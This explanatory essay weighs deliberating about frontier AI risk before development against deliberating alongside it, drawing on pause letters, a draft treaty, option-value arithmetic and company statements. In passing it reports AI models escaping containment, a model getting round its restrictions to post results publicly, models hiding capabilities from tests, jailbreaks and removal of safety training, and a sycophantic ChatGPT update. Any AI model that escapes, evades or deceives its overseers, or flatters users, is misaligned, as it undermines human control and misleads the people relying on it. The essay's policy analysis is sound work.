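# Should deliberation about AI risk come before development or alongside it? The evidence from global warming and nuclear energy

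## What it means to deliberate before or during development

Deliberation about a technology is the scientific assessment, public debate, negotiation and rule-making by which a society decides how to treat it. People who agree that AI requires deliberation disagree about when it should happen. They are mostly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which could do large harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Some want society to settle the rules before companies build or release these models, while others expect workable rules to come only from experience with them. Global warming and nuclear energy are relevant because governments have deliberated over both for decades while emissions rose and reactors ran, so one can check how long agreement took and what happened in the meantime.

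On the rules-first view, developers must wait to build or release AI until people have agreed on rules and put them in place. Whether developers may go ahead depends on the outcome of the deliberation.

On the parallel view, deliberation should continue while companies build AI systems and people use them, and should draw on lessons from both. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) proposes one version of this approach, "adaptive governance". Another is iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and learning from their use.

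Supporters of the paced view think development should continue, but no faster than safety work and oversight can keep pace. They would slow particular steps when oversight falls behind and let them speed up again once it has caught up.

### Before which step, and until when

"Before development" can mean several things. A society could stop research, the experiments that produce new methods. It could allow research but stop training, the long and expensive computation that turns data into a working model. It could allow training and testing but forbid internal use, in which a company's own staff use the model for tasks such as writing software or designing the next model. Or it could allow all of these and forbid only public release. The later the stop, the more the developers have learned and the more risk they have taken. Outsiders cannot misuse a model that stays in the laboratory, but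 a model that acts against its developers' wishes could do damage there. Because deployment includes both internal use and public release, two people who want rules "before deployment" may want them at different stages.

The stages also differ in how easily anyone can enforce a stop. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of forty years of risk management, the environmental law scholar Edward Parson counts risks from scientific research among the better-managed ones. Public agencies fund much of the work and can attach conditions or withdraw the money, and the researchers form networks small enough to debate the danger among themselves. When virologists set out to make lethal influenza viruses transmissible between mammals, the US government suspended funding while experts assessed the risk. Parson cautions that where nobody can estimate a danger, a harmless outcome may reflect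 either good judgement or luck. AI fits this pattern badly. Private companies hold most of the expertise and computing power, as Reuel and Undheim note, so a public funder has much less to withhold.

Deliberating before development also requires deciding when the wait ends. A moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, can run for a fixed period, as in the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In 2002 the US President's Council on Bioethics recommended a four-year moratorium on therapeutic cloning instead of a permanent ban, because with an expiry date neither side could cling to the status quo. Waiting for a rule is less predictable, since it ends only when a legislature or regulator acts, though a majority is usually enough. Waiting for a consensus can go on indefinitely. Under a formal consensus rule, a decision passes only if no party objects,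 so one party can hold up all the others. "Not until we have agreed" may therefore mean six months or thirty years, and people arguing about AI often don't specify which.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the timing problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge used the example of the car. In 1908 changing its design or use would have been easy, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time people could see it, they had arranged their work and their towns around driving.

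This Collingridge dilemma makes it hard either to regulate early or to wait for evidence. Early regulators know too little about a technology's effects, while those who wait face entrenchment, the process by which firms, workers and users come to depend on a technology and resist changes to it. Collingridge therefore favoured choices that people can correct. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer those with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy after a mistaken decision. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because mistakes in them are slow to discover and expensive to fix. He also saw competition between firms or states as an obstacle, since rivals tend to refine the approach they share and stop looking for others.

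Some later writers find the division into early and late too simple. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that a technology and its social setting shape each other throughout, so much of the useful steering happens midway, while developers are still working out what the technology is for. Parson objects on more empirical grounds that a new technology need not bring unfamiliar risks. If it does harm through a known pollutant, regulators can understand the harm before they understand the technology. They still tend to act late, but they do catch up, provided the delay does not cause irreversible damage.

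That exception offers little reassurance about AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where a single name covers many activities with different dangers and a rule can easily restrict the wrong ones. Parson also expects more trouble wherever the harm depends on how people choose to use a versatile tool, because those choices become visible only after the tool has been in use for some time. Both points make early knowledge harder to get without making late control any easier.

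A second difficulty is that the law is slow. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), by the legal scholar Gary Marchant, describes how technology changes faster than the law responds, leaving some problems under outdated regulation and others under no meaningful oversight. Legal scholars call this the "pacing problem"; a plainer name is governance lag. Legislatures can take up only a few subjects in a session and often need a crisis before they act, agencies must justify each rule at length, and courts follow precedent. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, yet Congress did not update the statute until 1996.

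Reuel and Undheim see the same lag in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, with duties that depended on the risk of each application. General-purpose models, which have no single application, came into wide use during the negotiations, and the negotiators had to add provisions for them. Reuel and Undheim argue that the law might have been largely ineffective against these models if they had arrived after it was enacted.

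The lag and the dilemma need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse. In 1908, a legislature that could pass a law in a week would still not have known what to require of cars. Perfect foresight would not have made Congress act any faster on food additives. Slowness is not always a fault, because a rule written too early can lock in an inferior version of a technology or tie regulators to a definition that soon becomes outdated.

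### What a wait is worth

Economists call the value of waiting "option value", meaning what one gains by postponing an irreversible choice until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify some restriction of an activity. In the model behind this idea, which Fisher (1997) restates in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the owner of a tract of land can preserve or develop it in each of two periods. Development is permanent, so preserving the land in the first period lets the owner make the choice in the second, when they know more.

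For example, a hypothetical technology has a 0.8 probability of being harmless and yielding 10 in each of two periods. It has a 0.2 probability of yielding nothing and doing irreversible harm of 60. Each sum weights the outcomes by their probabilities.

| Choice | Sum | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.8 × (10 + 10) − 0.2 × 60 = 16 − 12 | 4 |
| Wait one period, learn which case holds, build only if harmless | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
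| Wait one period, learn nothing | building late gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so do not build | 0 |
| Build now, when a cost of 10 stops the harm | 0.8 × (10 + 10) − 0.2 × 10 = 16 − 2 | 14 |

Building now has a positive expected value. Waiting to learn whether harm would follow has a higher one, even though it gives up a whole period of benefits, because it avoids the harm altogether. This is true even for someone who is indifferent to risk. With these payoffs, however, building now becomes the better choice once the probability of harm falls below one in seven.

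There are two ways to state the gain. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the value of the best choice available without waiting from the value of waiting and learning, which gives 8 − 4 = 4. Fisher compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning, which gives 8 − 0 = 8, the value of the information to someone who has already decided not to build yet. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) treats the two as separate concepts. The relevant figure in a dispute over whether to build now is 4.

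### The questions that divide the views

People can accept that arithmetic and still disagree about AI, because they would put different facts into it. Much depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A repair that costs 10 raises the value of building now from 4 to 14, compared with 8 for waiting, and even a repair that costs 39 would leave building slightly ahead. But "irreversible" can mean different things. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, remarks that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs one way. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade if left alone and how far people could reverse them if they tried. For example, a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall copies that other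 people have already downloaded.

The example also assumes that one can learn without building. If knowledge comes only from making and using the technology, the wait is worth 0 and building now, at 4, is better. Anyone who wants to wait therefore has to explain where the knowledge will come from, and the answer depends on the stage. A halt to all research would cut off most sources, while a halt to public release would still let a company test the finished model. According to the same forum post, waiting may also improve the action itself. Suppose that a period of safety work cuts the probability of harm from 0.2 to 0.05. Building after the wait is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5, more than building now, even if nobody has found out which case holds.

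The value of waiting also depends on how long agreement takes. The example allows one period for it. If agreement takes both periods, the harmless technology never yields anything, and waiting is worth 0 however much people have learned. Delay can also do damage, depending on what is delayed. In the OECD chapter's case, global warming, governments that postpone controls avoid spending money they could never recover, but warming continues while they wait and may be just as irreversible. Option value can be used to argue for postponing a rule or for postponing a technology, even though these are opposite choices.

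The last assumption is that no one builds during the delay. Suppose that one country waits while a rival may build in the first period, and that any harm falls on both. If the rival builds, the waiting country learns from the result and can build in the second period if the technology proves safe, but it still suffers the harm if it does not, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4. If the rival builds with probability r, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − r) − 4 × r, or 8 − 12r, which is less than the 4 from building now when r exceeds one third. A country that would wait under a reliable agreement may therefore have reason to build now if there is no such agreement, even if it agrees with its rival about the technology's dangers.

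## The case for settling the rules before building

A country gains little by waiting if its rivals keep building, so advocates of rules first mostly ask for halts that would bind every developer. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme technological risks, organised two of the best-known appeals, an open letter in March 2023 and a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. A month later, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, published a draft treaty. The Statement and the draft treaty both concern superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform every human at nearly all mental work.

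### What the three texts ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also said that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that it will do good and that they can manage its risks, but it did not make that confidence a condition for ending the pause. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledged that the regulators, audits and other measures it wanted would take longer than six months. The institute hoped the pause would channel political will towards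 them.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no time limit. The prohibition would end only once there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported building it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns a demand of this kind into legal articles. The treaty would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². People could keep using existing models, but the upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use. The treaty would also restrict research into better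 algorithms, because these have cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the monitoring threshold. The halt would last until researchers had made real progress on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

| | Letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 | Draft treaty, November 2025 |
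|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| When the halt may end | After six months or more | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | When alignment methods have a record of success and controls on misuse are in place; states would negotiate the details |
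| Who decides that it may end | The letter names nobody | The Statement names nobody | An executive council, at first the United States and China |

Only the two later texts set a condition that deliberation has to meet. Scher and colleagues expect meeting it could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt anyone can count on it being enough.

The 2023 letter has 31,810 signatures on the Institute's website. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 at the launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies. The Institute admitted that pranksters had added some false names and that not every signatory agreed with the whole text. Musk later founded an AI laboratory, xAI. In July 2026, the campaign's own site showed 71,390 signatures for the 2025 Statement, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign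 group Ekō. A list on the Institute's main site gives 134,015, so the total is uncertain. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The draft treaty has no signatories, and Scher and colleagues say that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to accept it.

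### Why the rules would have to come first

Societies usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, which works only if they survive the accidents and can still change course. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted attacks and even wars that AI sets off. They treat a permanent loss of human control over AI systems separately, because nobody would then be able to improve the rules. The option value of waiting is greatest for this risk. The strength of the argument depends on how likely such an outcome is, and the evidence on that consists of opinions. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

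The second argument is Collingridge's point about entrenchment, which supporters of a halt apply to machines as well as to interests. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would be harder to enforce later, even if every government wanted one, because specialised chips would have spread further and states might have built secret computing centres. Once somebody has trained a model capable of catastrophe, regulators would also have to control every computer that could run it, which requires far more intrusive inspection than monitoring a few large training runs. Social entrenchment is fast too. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, a summary of a speech by its founder Claudia Chwalisz, warns that when debate catches up, "norms are already shaped by default". Still, as Parson observed, late regulators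 do catch up unless the delay causes irreversible harm.

Supporters also say that whoever imposes a risk should have to show that it is acceptable. Their model is drug licensing. Under a US law of 1938, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling if the regulator raised no objection within a set period. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, and to wait for approval before selling it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants the same for AI. According to *SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?*, a third party's summary of a debate he took part in, he thinks governments would then not have to define superintelligence or list every danger. The developer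 would have to show, for instance, that its system will not teach terrorists to make bioweapons or escape human control.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a safe system would bring a benefit B, a catastrophe would do harm H, and the probability of catastrophe is p. The expected value of permission is then (1 − p) × B − p × H, which is positive only if p is less than B ÷ (B + H). If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the developer must bring the probability below 1%. Someone can therefore want to refuse permission while believing that the system is very probably safe. However, the longer the refusal would last, the more benefits would be lost and the stronger the developer's case becomes.

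Drug licensing fits the release of a model better than its training. A drug company may synthesise a compound and test it on animals, then, with permission, on people in stages, and the licence depends on the results of those trials. Requiring proof that a model is safe before it is trained would be like requiring trial results before the trial. Tegmark's opponent in the debate was Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House on AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the programme notes for a podcast that carried the debate, lists the limits of drug-style regulation among the points they discussed.

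The fourth argument is that everyone is owed a say beforehand, because everyone would bear the risk. The 2023 signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". When the 2025 Statement appeared, Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, said that no developer had asked humanity whether this was acceptable. In a poll of Americans that the Institute had commissioned, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" overstates this result, since people can reject the status quo for many reasons. A poll also records first reactions, so it is weak evidence of what people would decide after hearing both sides.

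A right to be consulted about AI does not by itself determine whether consultation must come before development. Chwalisz, who wants citizens' assemblies to have real power over AI, says in the same speech that governing it "isn't about slowing down innovation". Citizens can deliberate while companies build, as long as citizens can still reverse what they dislike.

### Why testing before release may come too late

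In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, the researcher David Janků argues against letting companies train whatever they like as long as regulators test each model before release. He gives several reasons to distrust the tests. Users found ways round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had been tested. Others can retrain a model after it has passed, and researchers have removed safety training for as little as $200. A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Models that keep learning in use may drift away from the version regulators tested.

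These are good reasons to expect a test before release to miss things, but most of them support monitoring after release as much as rules before training. Janků's remaining reason bears more directly on development. A dangerous model exists inside the laboratory before anyone can test it, so thieves could steal it or staff could let it out by mistake, as happened when Meta's LLaMA model leaked. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of containment that summer and into another company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation at the time. Because the harm came from a test, a rule that applied only on release would not have prevented it. Stricter containment might have been enough, though, without any limit on training.

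Janków proposes that states decide which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before development starts. This requires judging a model that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues concede that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and conclude that the limit should be low enough to leave a wide margin. People who are less worried draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. At a February 2024 panel reported in Wodecki's *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (2024), Francesca Rossi of IBM and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accepted regulation of products but opposed limits on research. Rossi argued that AI research is itself a means of reducing the risk. If she is right, a halt that included research would also delay the safety work needed to lift it.

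### Precaution and its own risks

These arguments draw on the precautionary principle, which 172 governments endorsed in environmental policy at the 1992 Rio summit. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The rule is modest, since it covers only measures that are worth their cost and does not tell governments to forbid anything. A 1998 meeting of scientists and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The 2025 Statement is closer to the Wingspread position than to the Rio principle.

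In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that stronger versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance because there are risks on every side. A regulator who holds back a new drug until it is certainly safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. A principle that forbids every action that might cause serious harm would also forbid precautions like these. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the risks of something new but not the risks of going without it.

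Sunstein keeps a narrower form of precaution for catastrophes, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, regulators may have reason to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. Because maximin could justify any sacrifice to avoid a far-fetched danger, he requires regulators to consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates a catastrophic risk of its own.

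A six-month pause in training would meet Sunstein's conditions fairly easily, since little would be lost if the danger proved imaginary. A halt of several decades is harder to justify. Supporters try to limit the losses by leaving existing AI in use, which the 2023 signatories called a long "AI summer", and the draft treaty exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would still lose beneficial capabilities, and that monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. They argue that the current path carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. On that argument, a long halt meets Sunstein's conditions only for readers who already think superintelligence is feasible and fairly near.

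### Whether broad consensus could ever arrive

A more practical objection is that the conditions in the 2025 Statement may never be met, so "not yet" would in effect mean "never". A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met them. Ball said he would have kept silent about a flat declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part troubled him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. He also feared that only a global body with almost unlimited power could enforce it.

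"Broad" consensus is less than unanimity, and the Institute said in 2023 that it did not think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible. But the Statement does not specify how many scientists must agree, which disciplines count, or how to measure public buy-in. Requiring nine-tenths of scientists to agree could mean a much longer wait than requiring two-thirds. Scientists who expect no danger from superintelligence and those who think it cannot be made safe would also have to move towards a common view, and neither group has much incentive to do so while the question is theoretical.

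Tegmark defends the Statement by comparing it to the campaign against child labour, whose leaders demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that limits on child labour are much easier to implement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, supposed that the drafters had added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz, who also signed, notes that many critics think superintelligence is far off, so by their own account a sensible version of the ban would barely affect companies for the next few years. That depends on where the limit is set. The draft treaty has the same aim, but its limit is below the level of models that the public was already using in 2025.

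Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed both appeals, denies that the Statement is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That answers the objection if superintelligence can never be made safe, because it should then never be built, just as a drug that fails every trial should stay off the market. But the objection still holds if developers solve the safety problem and distrust, rivalry or dislike of the technology prevents agreement. A drug regulator has to decide on the evidence. The Statement provides no such body, and its second condition would let the public refuse a system that every scientist considered safe.

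Other campaigners openly accept a permanent ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would prohibit superintelligence, with no condition for lifting the ban. For advanced AI short of superintelligence, the bill would pause development only until a new federal department had written safety rules. This condition avoids the problem of consensus, since a department can finish its rules while scientists still disagree. The newspaper says the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

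Scher and colleagues come closest to saying what evidence would be enough. They suggest an alignment research field with years of success behind it, settled agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. Bengio asks for a scientific account of how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, a much weaker test. None of them claims that the evidence exists today. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher who supports the Statement, told an event with Sanders that science has so far found no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to a transcript in Pekingnology.

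The evidence that Scher and colleagues propose has a weakness that follows partly from their own view of alignment. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in very capable systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. During the halt, however, researchers could build their record of success only on weaker systems, and years of good results there would not show that the methods still work on very capable ones. The monitored project is a partial remedy, because it would let development resume slowly and under inspection while some uncertainty remained.

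The treaty might also not last until its conditions were met. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders who suspected a secret programme elsewhere might have to choose between the risk of not responding and the risk of leaving the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

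## The case for deliberating while systems are built and used

Supporters of deliberating alongside development argue that a long halt would leave researchers with only weaker systems to study. Without a working system, they say, people can only compare guesses about it, whereas building and using one shows them what it can do, what people want from it and how it fails. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (February 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who studies internet governance, and Urs Gasser, who studies public policy, give an example from the early railways. The authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded, so rules written before any train had run might well have addressed the wrong danger.

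People can also learn from a small release before they risk a large one. In the earlier example, a system has a 0.8 probability of yielding a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and a 0.2 probability of doing irreversible harm of 60. Suppose the developer can first release the system at a tenth of full scale, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, and that this trial shows whether the system is harmful.

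| Choice | Sum | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Release in full now | 0.8 × (10 + 10) − 0.2 × 60 | 4 |
| Release a tenth, then the rest if it proves harmless | 0.8 × (1 + 10) − 0.2 × 6 | 7.6 |
| The same, but people overlook the harm three times in ten | 7.6 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 | 4 |
| The same, but the small release can do the whole harm | 0.8 × (1 + 10) − 0.2 × 60 | −3.2 |

Waiting for an answer that arrives by itself is worth 8. The trial is worth almost as much, and it works even when waiting would produce no answer. But the gain disappears if people overlook the harm three times in ten, and it becomes a loss if a small release can do as much damage as a large one. The case for deliberating alongside development therefore depends on early AI failures staying small and on somebody noticing them.

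### OpenAI's argument for gradual release

OpenAI gave the best-known version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. The company proposed iterative deployment, which meant releasing successively more powerful systems and learning from each, so that nobody would face a situation with only "one shot to get it right". It argued that a gradual transition would give policymakers time to understand and regulate the technology, and would let people work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan in the abstract.

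The 2023 statement also had limits that people tend to forget. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. It thought developers might at some point need an independent review before training a model, and that the most advanced developers might have to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained what the argument assumes by contrasting two views of progress. If AI jumps suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, developers can only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI said it had done this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld. If progress is continuous, each system resembles the one before it, so developers make the next system safe by learning from the current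 one. OpenAI had come to believe that progress is continuous, and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had first published a smaller version of GPT-2, and Brundage thought this gradual release was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, a company can deploy iteratively and still hold a model back while others examine the risks, because learning from use doesn't require releasing models quickly.

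OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) argued that AI at roughly the current level should spread everywhere, with minimal extra regulation for most developers. But it said nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it. It also said that studying real systems could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still defended iterative deployment in November 2026 as the only known way to make AI safe, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). Greg Brockman, the company's president, recalled an early debate about whether to keep systems out of the real world until they were finished. He found that option more frightening, because somebody would then have to switch on a powerful system that nobody had tried in a weaker form.

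Brockman argues persuasively against developing a powerful system in secret and then releasing it in a single launch. But most people who want rules to come first would stop developers from training the system at all. His argument is a good objection to their position only if somebody is going to build the system anyway.

### Few rules, or rules that change often

People who want deliberation to run alongside development disagree about how many rules should apply in the meantime. The US policy analyst Adam Thierer argued for very few in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He would let people experiment with new technologies unless those who want a restriction can make a compelling case that the technology would cause serious harm. This reverses the burden of proof used in drug licensing. Society would deal with most problems after they appeared, through the courts, existing law,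 competition and changes in people's habits. His model is the commercial internet, which American companies built without asking a regulator to approve each new service.

The investor Marc Andreessen leaves even less room for regulation. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) treats his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as representative of accelerationism, a movement that considers AI regulation premature and a threat to innovation. Accelerationists want almost no rules, so their approach leaves very little regulation that experience could improve.

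Reuel and Undheim propose a much stricter approach, adaptive governance, in which governments impose binding minimum standards now, based on current knowledge, and revise them as evidence comes in. Standing committees inside government would bring in outside experts, review the technology at fixed intervals and recommend changes, which could become law through a shortened procedure. Companies would have to register incidents so that the committees did not depend on what companies chose to tell them. Reuel and Undheim also suggest directing about 3% of AI investment to governance and safety.

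Reuel and Undheim illustrate the need with the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Better algorithms could make a model below that threshold just as capable as one above it, and companies might design models to stay under it. The final text of the Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold without a new law, much as Reuel and Undheim recommend, so they are wrong to complain that it has no provision for doing so.

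Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue against both waiting to regulate AI and believing that legislators have only one chance to do so. They compare postponing all rules until the effects of AI are clear to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. Legislators who act early can correct their mistakes later, so they should expect to make some and set up regulators who can learn from them. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that this is hard, because it is difficult to assemble a majority for a rule and institutions prefer stability. Rules tend to stay in place even when evidence counts against them.

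A revision may also have little to do with evidence. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would amend the AI Act before all of it had come into force, and commentators attributed the decision to pressure from the Trump administration. Frequent revision gives companies and governments more chances to lobby. Reuel and Undheim list this danger, regulatory capture, among the drawbacks of their own proposal, along with weak oversight, shallow analysis and uncertainty for business. Their remedies include outside review boards, set periods for public consultation and transition periods in which old and new rules both apply. All of these take time, so a government that adopted them would lose some of the speed that was supposed to close the governance lag.

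Reuel and Undheim disagree with Thierer mostly about who does the learning. Thierer relies on companies, customers and courts, which respond once an injury has an identifiable victim and cause. Reuel and Undheim rely on officials, who could in principle act on a pattern of near misses before anyone is hurt.

### Whether a pause in 2023 would have taught much

The most direct argument that 2023 was too early for deliberation comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he recalls the proposals for a pause and asks what researchers would have done with the time (Amodei, 2026). He argues that models could not yet act coherently as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and were incapable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to investigating human psychology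 by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of information about what can go wrong.

Amodei now wants to slow development down, but he has a commercial interest in the question because his company grew enormously in the years a pause would have interrupted. His argument also covers only part of what the open letter of March 2023 requested. The letter asked for audits, regulators and shared safety protocols as well as research, and governments could have begun work on those without a more capable model to examine. They might have chosen the wrong measures, since rules written for the chatbots of 2023 could have failed to cover agents, just as the first draft of the AI Act failed to cover general-purpose models. But a regulator with staff, money and a legal right to inspect laboratories would have been useful whichever systems came next.

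If Amodei is right about the research, the best time to study a danger is after models begin to show it and before they can do great damage. Nobody can be sure how long that interval lasts. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and he fears that agents could be capable of catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. So developers who wait for models that show a danger may have little time left to use what they learn.

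### What use has revealed

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in spring 2025 is a good example of deliberation working alongside development. On 25 April, the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it markedly more flattering. According to OpenAI, the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained publicly, and on 28 April the company began to restore the previous version. Wide use had exposed the fault within three days, and OpenAI could reverse the update.

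The company's review that May complicates the case. OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, but none of its tests checked for flattery. The small group of users who tried the update had liked it, as people often do when they are flattered. However, some of the company's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. It could have discovered at least part of the problem before the launch by taking those testers more seriously. It also could not undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice in the meantime.

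OpenAI could withdraw the update only because it had not published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it had, anyone who preferred the flattering version could have kept it. In 2023 OpenAI listed open-sourcing among the ways to spread the use of AI. By 2025 it was saying that developers should consider, before sharing a model's weights, how a malicious user might modify the model. Independent researchers can still learn a great deal by examining a published model directly, but what they learn can improve only the next model. Even someone who accepts the parallel view therefore has reason to want deliberation about weights to happen before they are published.

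A developer can also learn from use without releasing anything to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works unsupervised for very long periods and was given to a limited number of the company's staff. The model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not covered. In one case it was told to report results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it got round its restrictions and posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

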